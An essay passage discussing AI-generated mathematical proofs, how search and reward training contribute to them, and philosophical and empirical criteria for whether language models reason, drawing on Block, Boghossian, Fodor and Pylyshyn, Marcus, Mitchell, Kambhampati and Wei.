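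The proof has no readable version yet. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The theorem is much more famous than the unit distance result, but it is weaker evidence about originality because outsiders can't yet tell which ideas in the proof are new.

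### Proposing, checking and searching

A language model's most probable continuation of an open problem is unlikely to be a proof. But a model can make many attempts, and a reliable check can pick out the one that works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A majority vote, like the one that corrected single moves in the Tower of Hanoi, would be useless here because correct answers are so rare.

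Checking partway through helps even more. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model proposes the right one a tenth of the time. Without checks, getting all ten right would take about ten billion attempts on average. If the model could identify each right step as it went, it would need only about 100 proposals on average. Real mathematics falls between these cases, because a checker can verify that a step is valid but usually not that it helps complete the proof.

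Search still depends on the learned patterns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,700 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. The network has to make useful steps probable enough for a search to find them, and it presumably learns to do this from training on existing mathematics.

This also helps explain the contrast that Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) draws between the unit distance proof and Apple's finding that reasoning models collapse on simple puzzles. One illegal move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution, but a search for a proof can include any number of wrong steps if the model notices and abandons them. The model that found the unit distance proof had no outside checker while it worked, so it must have caught its wrong steps within its chain of thought.

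Models sometimes misjudge their own proofs, and so do their developers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at a set of research problems in February 2026. The company thought at least five were probably correct, but changed its mind about another after outside experts examined it. Formal checking is more dependable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers, none of them checked in Lean, have since been retracted because of a sign error. The blog still recommends extra tests for Lean code written by AI. Lean has had at least one bug in its core, and a valid proof may be of a slightly different theorem from the one intended, as the Yang–Mills committee found.

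Companies can also run searches on a very large scale. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that took 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent, to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

### What reward training adds

Reward training, unlike training on human text, reinforces whatever worked in a model's own attempts, so a model can in principle learn methods that no person has written down.

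In reward training, a model can learn only from its successes. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, will include a success about 15% of the time. If its chance is one in a million, almost every group will contain only failures, and the model will learn nothing from them. Reward training might therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

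Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reward training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The invented figures below show why the choice of k matters:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
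|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the original with one attempt at each problem, but the original solves more problems when both have 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The original models also already gave a fair probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that reward training, as practised then, had made existing abilities more reliable but had lost some of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add new abilities.

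One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had read some of the chains of thought to guard against this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On recent AIME problems, the reward-trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. That result depends on how well the judging model can spot bad reasoning.

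Another reply is that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the original when given many attempts, or did worse. So reward training can apparently add abilities, but it doesn't always.

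The distinction also matters less for long arguments. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 200-step proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raised that rate to 99.9%, the model would succeed 82% of the time. The original model could also produce the proof with enough attempts, so training would have added nothing by the standard of pass@k, but in practice only the trained model could produce it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this comparison on the unit distance model, because the company has released neither that model nor the version from before its reward training.

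### Recombination in human proofs

Mathematicians can in principle write any ordinary proof in Lean, where each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. If a sceptic accepts all these proofs but objects that the models only recombined known methods, that objection, taken literally, would therefore disqualify every proof.

The objection is more plausible if it refers to whole methods, such as class field towers, but it would then also disqualify a lot of admired human work. Erdős's construction combined a square grid with long-known facts about sums of two squares. Hendrik Lenstra took a known tool into a new area, much as the model did, when he used class field towers to build codes. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes another AI proof, of a theorem in quantum computing that he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his paper stopped and uses further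 techniques to get past the limits of his strategy, which mathematicians would normally call progress if a colleague had done it.

Some proofs seem to require more than this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers contrasts the unit distance result with Guth and Katz's work on a related Erdős problem, which brought new and unexpected tools into the field. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he had assumed a proof of the conjecture would take a major new idea.

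Gowers proposes a rough measure of the difference. Let k be the length, in bits, of a set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, and let t be the time the expert would then need. The difficulty is about

2^k + t

because someone without the hints might have to try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits allow about a thousand and thirty bits about a billion. The hints for the unit distance problem might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number fields of increasing size. The first is only one bit, though a valuable one, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short and that Guth and Katz's proof would need a longer one. He admits that this is speculation.

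On this measure, recombination is a matter of degree. The sceptic's claim becomes that models find only proofs that need few hints, which evidence could refute. The unit distance proof is consistent with that claim. The Riemann proof might refute it, but nobody can estimate how many hints that proof needs without a readable version, and Alpöge supplied some of them himself. Gowers doubts that any such limit will last, because he sees no sign in the model's chain of thought that it searches much less efficiently than people do.

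Bloom points out that to solve the problem, a person would have needed to care about it, doubt the conjecture, persist with number fields and know class field theory. Few people meet all four conditions, whereas the model combined wide knowledge with unusual persistence. This may explain why the model succeeded first, but it doesn't make its argument less original.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

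Mathematics suits both reward training and search because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right about the chasm, success at proofs may be a poor guide to how well models reason about history, policy or business strategy, where nobody can quickly establish which answer is right.

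The gap also exists within mathematics. The autumn proofs passed formal checks, but the Yang–Mills submission at first stated too weak a theorem and did not credit its sources, and the Riemann proof has no usable explanation. No program can fully check whether a definition captures what physicists mean or whether an explanation helps a reader.

The unit distance proof fits this account less well. The model wrote it as ordinary mathematical text, which people had to check, and Shankar thought it quite well written. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories, choosing definitions and asking interesting questions before long. Rewards for training models to do such work would have to come from a source other than a proof checker, such as experts or other models, whose judgements would be slower or less reliable.

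## What should count as reasoning

Mathematicians can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether the model that wrote it was reasoning. They may disagree about how the model works, or only about what "reasoning" means. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several criteria for reasoning. Some are based on what a system can do and others on how it does it, so the same model can meet one criterion and fail another.

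### Conversation as a test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Three centuries earlier, René Descartes had also treated sensible conversation as a mark of reason. *Language and Thought* (2025) follows this tradition and argues that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many subjects. The essay requires only that a system draw reasonable conclusions from a described situation without merely repeating memorised text, which it acknowledges is a fairly low bar.

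Language models now pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) reports that some people infer from this that the models think, others say the models pass without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

One objection is that the result depends on the judge. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

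Block considers a stricter version of the Turing test that has no judge. A system counts as intelligent, meaning that it has thought or reason, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Chollet also assesses systems by their performance, but his criterion is how efficiently they acquire skills, taking their prior experience into account.

### A machine that looks up its replies

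Block then describes a machine that meets the stricter standard without thinking. Its programmers consider every remark that could open an hour-long conversation and store one sensible reply to each. For every remark that could follow, they store another reply, and so on for the whole hour. The machine only has to look up the reply stored for the conversation so far. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

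Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant but are not evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

A natural reply is that nobody could store such a table. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. If the table stores a single reply to each remark, only the questioner's 50 sentences can vary, but that still leaves 10^750 branches. Even if each parameter in a trillion-parameter network could hold a complete reply, the network would have replies to one opening remark in a thousand, and none to any second remark.

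Block accepts that the numbers are enormous but thinks they don't affect his argument. The criterion he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He is right about that, but the numbers still matter as evidence. A network that replies sensibly to many unpredictable remarks can't be using Block's table, so behaviour can rule out some processes even if it doesn't define intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with Block for another reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

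Ruling out a lookup table leaves many other possibilities. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, because ordinary people get bored and misread questions. Such a machine would partly resemble the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

The right kind of process is harder to specify. Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't be more specific. One proposal is that an intelligent system must avoid the explosive growth in resources that the table requires. Block replies that a table might qualify in a short test if the system only has to postpone this growth, and that people might not qualify if the system has to avoid it completely. His argument therefore excludes an extreme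 case but gives little help in classifying a real network.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (2012), by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, starts with an example. You remember that it rained last night, you know that rain makes the streets wet, and you conclude that the streets are wet. On his account, this is an inference only if you take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason.

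The condition is meant to separate inference from association. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a gloomy person who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought leads to the second, but having fun is not his reason for believing that the suffering exists.

A puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895 raises a problem for this condition. Suppose someone accepts both premises about the rain but asks why they should accept that the streets are wet. We might add a third premise, that if the first two are true, the streets are wet. They accept this too, and ask why the three premises require the conclusion. We could go on adding premises forever. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief to reason from, every inference seems to need another inference before it.

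Boghossian thinks the regress could arise both when a thinker comes to see the support and when they act on it. He replies that in basic cases the support strikes the thinker as obvious, so they don't have to infer it. To explain how they can act on it without a further inference, he points to a tennis player who intends to use a backhand for balls to the left and a forehand for balls to the right. The player follows this general plan without reasoning about each ball. Boghossian admits that these answers need a fuller defence.

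Others would change the condition or give it up. *Inference and the taking condition* treats taking as an aspect of believing instead of a separate belief. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition.

Another worry is that much human inference seems to fail the taking condition. People who infer from rain that the streets are wet rarely think about whether the rain supports that conclusion. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we normally think we gain by inference. Boghossian answers that the taking can be tacit. For example, someone learning to use a phone follows the instructions consciously, later unlocks it without thinking, and recalls the instructions if something goes wrong. He adds that people can always put "so" before the conclusion of even a quick inference, which suggests that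 they regard it as supported.

Boghossian counts children's inferences but excludes those of animals and machines. He excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. He makes clear that this exclusion follows from the notion of inference he chose to study. We can't use it to predict any mistake that a machine would make.

He also requires a conclusion to rest on its premises. This is easier to test, because changing the premises should change the conclusion. When Nadgir and colleagues swapped an equation in their algebra model's chain of thought, its conclusion usually did change. A model's explanation after the fact can't replace this test, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition showed.

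### Systematic thoughts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a criterion based on structure. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and called this systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. The same structure would explain productivity, the capacity to form new thoughts of any complexity.

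Fodor and Pylyshyn used this against neural networks. A researcher could apparently train a network to represent one of the two thoughts about John and Mary without the other, so nothing about networks explained why the abilities to think them go together. They argued that a network with the right kind of parts and rules would just be a way of building a traditional symbol system.

Smolensky offered tensor products as an answer to this challenge. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a vector aren't really present in it and so can't cause anything. McCoy and colleagues' experiments weaken that reply, because editing such parts in GPT-OSS usually changed its answers to match the edit.

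Fodor and McLaughlin's other complaint, that nothing in the design of a network guarantees systematicity, holds up better. The "hedgehog" experiments support it. Networks can apparently become systematic, but how systematic they become depends on their training.

People aren't perfectly systematic in practice either, since they do better on one of the two versions of Wason's card task than on the other. A supporter of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people have the general capacity but don't always use it. But a supporter of neural networks could say the same about a model that fails on unfamiliar wording.

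Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, discuss a related theory by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which a step from one thought to another is an inference if a rule built into the thinker's mind produces it because of the form of the thoughts. The thinker doesn't have to reflect on the rule, and the rule doesn't have to be valid. Someone who reasons from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained" has made a bad inference, since a burst pipe would also wet the streets, but it is still an inference. So on this theory, a wrong answer alone can't show that a model isn't reasoning.

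### Reasoning built from recognition

Some theorists reject the contrast between reasoning and pattern recognition. In 1987 the social scientist Howard Margolis argued that thinking is a series of recognised patterns, each of which prompts the next. He thought that explaining a judgement is separate from making it, so people's explanations needn't describe how they reached it.

The psychologist David Rumelhart and his colleagues gave the example of long multiplication in 1986. Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822, but anyone who knows the times tables can see that 3 × 2 is 6. They write down the 6, look at the page and recognise what to do next. Each step requires only recognition, and the earlier results stay on the page. With practice, people can imagine the page instead. A language model's chain of thought works in much the same way.

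The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose theory Gottlieb and colleagues also discuss, thinks even animals can infer by similarity. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them to death, but one group learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. On Buckner's view, a lioness who recognises this situation and attacks has made an inference, even if the sand turns out to be too shallow and she gets kicked.

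If recognising a pattern is enough for reasoning, Boghossian's gloomy man is hard to exclude, because his thoughts also follow a familiar pattern. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest distinguishing association from inference by what can change each. Someone who was sick after eating a fish dish may feel nauseous at its smell, even after learning that poison, not the fish, was the cause. The nausea fades only after repeated harmless exposure or after the smell becomes linked with something pleasant. An inference should change in response to a relevant fact.

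Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models change only in the ways that associations do. A model trained to continue "sleep" with "furiously" would stop doing so after training on Wikipedia, where the two words seldom occur together. Reward training discourages an output by attaching a low score to it, much as a bad experience would. They find conversation harder to classify but hold that it isn't rational persuasion either. They conclude that if these models think at all, they probably think only by association.

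This argument seems weakest when applied to conversation. In the *ImplicitHop* experiments, models answered two-step questions correctly when the prompt stated facts about invented names. The models could not have learned associations between those names in training, and reading the prompt didn't change their parameters. They responded to new information, as the proposed test requires of inference. With altered riddles, however, models often kept the familiar answer despite the new facts, as one would expect from association. By this test, the same model may infer in one case and associate in another.

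### Marcus and the training distribution

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. He restated the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* in 2025, after the Apple paper on the Tower of Hanoi appeared. He contrasts the networks with the seven-month-old infants in an experiment he published in 1999. After hearing sequences such as "ga ti ga", the infants could tell the same pattern from a different one when both used new syllables. Standard networks of the time could not extrapolate in this way.

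Marcus mentions a good objection to the Apple paper, that many people also fail the puzzle with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers to make up for such weaknesses, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. He adds that people often fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for models. Reliability is a reasonable thing to demand of a machine we depend on. But someone who loses track of eight disks may still have been reasoning, so unreliability alone doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning.

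His argument also depends on knowing what lies outside the training distribution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises this problem in the August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* Five years earlier, she had said that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance from one domain to another. She now says that large language models are "trained on everything", so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. She doesn't know how to apply the idea of transfer, especially in mathematics.

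### Mitchell and Kambhampati on right answers

Mitchell considers it creative to combine two unexpected ideas into something that works, as the model did in the unit distance proof. But she wants to know how many wrong paths it took and how it recognised the right one. Her earlier essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* says that reasoning is generally thought to require abstraction. Someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers and quickly learn to add in another base. By this standard, GPT-4's poor results in base nine are evidence against its ability to reason about addition.

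Mitchell's remedy is better experiments. She cites Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that answered sums by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it failed when it couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it had been reading people's faces. A similar control showed that an AI system that seemed to understand scientific diagrams could answer the questions without seeing the diagrams. Mitchell also recommends varying the test questions, studying failures, and distinguishing what a system does on a test from what it is capable of.

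In the July essay from Quanta Magazine, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati explains models' success more specifically as "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. (Nadgir and colleagues also place models on a spectrum between the two.) He compares a chain of thought to the mumbling that can help a person remember something. In his view, the words matter only if they make a useful continuation more likely.

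Several results support him. His laboratory replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal task didn't get worse. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could sometimes work as well as words. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

These results show that an answer need not be based on the readable chain, though it sometimes may be. In the last study, at least 40% of the steps had an effect. How much the words matter probably depends on the task and on what the model learned to do with them.

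Kambhampati's account also needs a limit on what counts as retrieval. If combining known methods into a proof that nobody had written is approximate retrieval, it is hard to say what a model would have to do to refute him. His claim that models mostly don't learn the underlying algorithm is easier to test, since it implies they should eventually fail on longer versions of the same problem.

### The case for current models

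Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defends the opposite view in the same essay. He says of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and points out that people don't use Lean when they reason. He invites readers to look at the chain of thought. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two people rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders can't check the original.

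Bubeck also calls the Apple results "wrong". He blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. That may be true of those puzzles, but in *ExeWorldBench* the later GPT-6 Astra still lost accuracy on long sequences of mechanical events.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* makes a philosophical case that imitating reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning if it solves problems. The paper accepts that models lack human understanding but argues that they can imitate the process by writing out possible steps, testing them and correcting mistakes. It also says that such reasoning is brittle, because models have no experience of the world and little common sense.

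The same paper discusses an objection by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who think that models can't strictly deduce anything because they only have data. People also have theories about what causes what, so they can reject a claim as impossible however often they hear it. The paper answers that models can correct themselves. The proofs in Lean are a stronger answer, since the models had to find lines that passed Lean's strict checks.

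### A rule and its mirage

In July 2026, Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, argued that a model could match a rule on every test we give it and still not have learned the rule. Wei's example is a simple language for combining "true" and "false". A sentence can be as complicated as

either (both true and it is not the case that false) or false

with the brackets added here for clarity. The innermost part, "it is not the case that false", is true. That makes the part in brackets true, and so the whole sentence is true. Wei says that a system has structural generalisation if it can evaluate every such expression, however deeply nested. An ordinary program that a person wrote can do this, so the interesting question is whether a network can learn to do it from a limited number of examples.

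The argument uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. Roughly, TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Circuits for NC¹ may get deeper as the input gets longer, but only slowly. Evaluating nested true-or-false formulas is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. Most complexity theorists assume that TC⁰ is the smaller class. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough to evaluate all such formulas. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, so it would fail on some of them.

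A chain of thought seems to remove this limit. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain allows more computation. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer with suitable parameters and a long enough chain can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer.

Wei accepts this but relies on a different result, from *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026). They asked whether a transformer trained on short chains would learn a method that also works on longer ones. In an idealised model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, they found that a transformer can reliably extend only methods for problems in TC⁰, however long its chain of thought. Wei infers that the network learns a "mirage" that matches the rule over some range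 but differs from it on infinitely many longer inputs.

The two results are compatible because the earlier work shows that suitable parameters exist, while Kraus and colleagues ask whether training on short examples would find them. However, their theorem doesn't establish how far beyond the training length the failure begins, and real training differs from their idealised version, so the theorem doesn't show that transformers can't learn the rule well enough for practical use.

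### Labels and recorded changes

Kraus and colleagues also show how to remove the limit. Transformers have trouble finding the latest value of something that has changed several times, but they are good at counting. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the chain records every change to it. If the chain contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the variable must now be 1. The model can work this out from the two counts, without finding the last change.

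They also give every position its own label, so the model can refer to it directly. If the supply of labels is unlimited and the chains record changes in this way, transformers in the idealised setting can learn to simulate any Turing machine.

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers with 25 million parameters. They trained the models on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 60. One task was to say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. The model failed on longer strings when it used an ordinary chain, but a chain that recorded changes worked up to twice the training length. On a task that tracks the order of five objects, labels alone extended good performance to 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes helped further. Numbered positions generally improved the results of three larger, ready-made language models.

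Wei objects that an unlimited set of labels gives up the idea of doing unlimited work with limited means. This is correct in principle, but a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and Kraus and colleagues point out that half that number of labels would be enough for any input that fits. People also use labels when they number the lines of a long calculation.

### Finite tests and human limits

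Wei is right that no finite test can prove that a system follows a rule at every length, because a large enough table could match all the answers. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar point about people. He imagined an operation, "quus", that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, their past answers fit both operations, but we don't usually conclude that they can't add.

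Wei goes further and says that a perfect score can't even be evidence that a model has learned the rule. This seems too strong. About 10^21 formulas combine 20 truth values with "and" and "or". A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and a table with one bit for each answer would need about 60 million times as much. If a network gets a large random sample of these formulas right, it can't be using a complete table. It might be using a shortcut that fails at greater depths, but researchers can look for one by testing deeper formulas or examining the network.

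People don't meet Wei's definition in practice either. They struggle with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which puts one clause inside another. According to Wei, nesting in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels, but SLOG, a standard test for models, goes to 12. It is meant to measure knowledge of the rules without reproducing human limits. With pencil and paper, a person can work through much deeper nesting by repeatedly replacing the innermost part, but will eventually make a mistake or run out of time. Block makes the same point about conversation, noting that no human could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

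We still say that people know a rule when limits of memory, attention or lifespan stop them from applying it. Block points out that this requires a theory of what happens inside the person, because we have to separate the mechanism that applies the rule from whatever interferes with it. We could treat a network the same way if we understood its mechanism well enough, as with Nanda and colleagues' circuit for modular addition. Nobody has shown that the theorem by Kraus and colleagues applies to brains, or that human learning avoids a similar limit. The theorem is about learning from worked examples, whereas people often learn a rule from an explanation.

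### Disputes about words and predictions

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He suggested renaming such a part G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it understood anything. It helps in the same way to describe what a model does without using the word "reasoning". If two people expect the same results from every experiment on a model and disagree only about whether to say that it reasons, they are disagreeing about how to use the word.

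Some of the disagreements are of this kind. Whether a machine must be responsible for its conclusions makes no difference to which conclusions it will reach. Rumelhart and Kambhampati might describe the same sequence of recognised patterns, with one calling it reasoning and the other reserving the word for something more. Other claims do lead to predictions:

| Claim | What we should see on new inputs |
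|---|---|
| Networks break down outside their training distribution (Marcus) | Accuracy falls as inputs become less like the training data, even if the rule stays the same |
| A chain of thought mainly helps retrieval (Kambhampati) | Replacing its steps with irrelevant text changes few answers |
| A conclusion rests on its premises (Boghossian) | Cancelling a premise changes the conclusion |
| Thought is systematic (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | A model that handles one arrangement of familiar parts handles the others |
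| A network learns only a mirage of some rules (Wei) | Accuracy eventually fails on longer inputs, and more training examples only postpone this |

A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. It might handle every arrangement of familiar parts in short sentences but fail on long ones, or use its written premises faithfully after retrieving the wrong method. A yes-or-no answer to whether it reasons would leave out these differences.

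Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining their abilities away. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Neither position depends on the word "reasoning", but applying Linzen's standard requires some knowledge of how a system reaches its answers, because good scores on familiar problems don't guarantee reliability on new ones.
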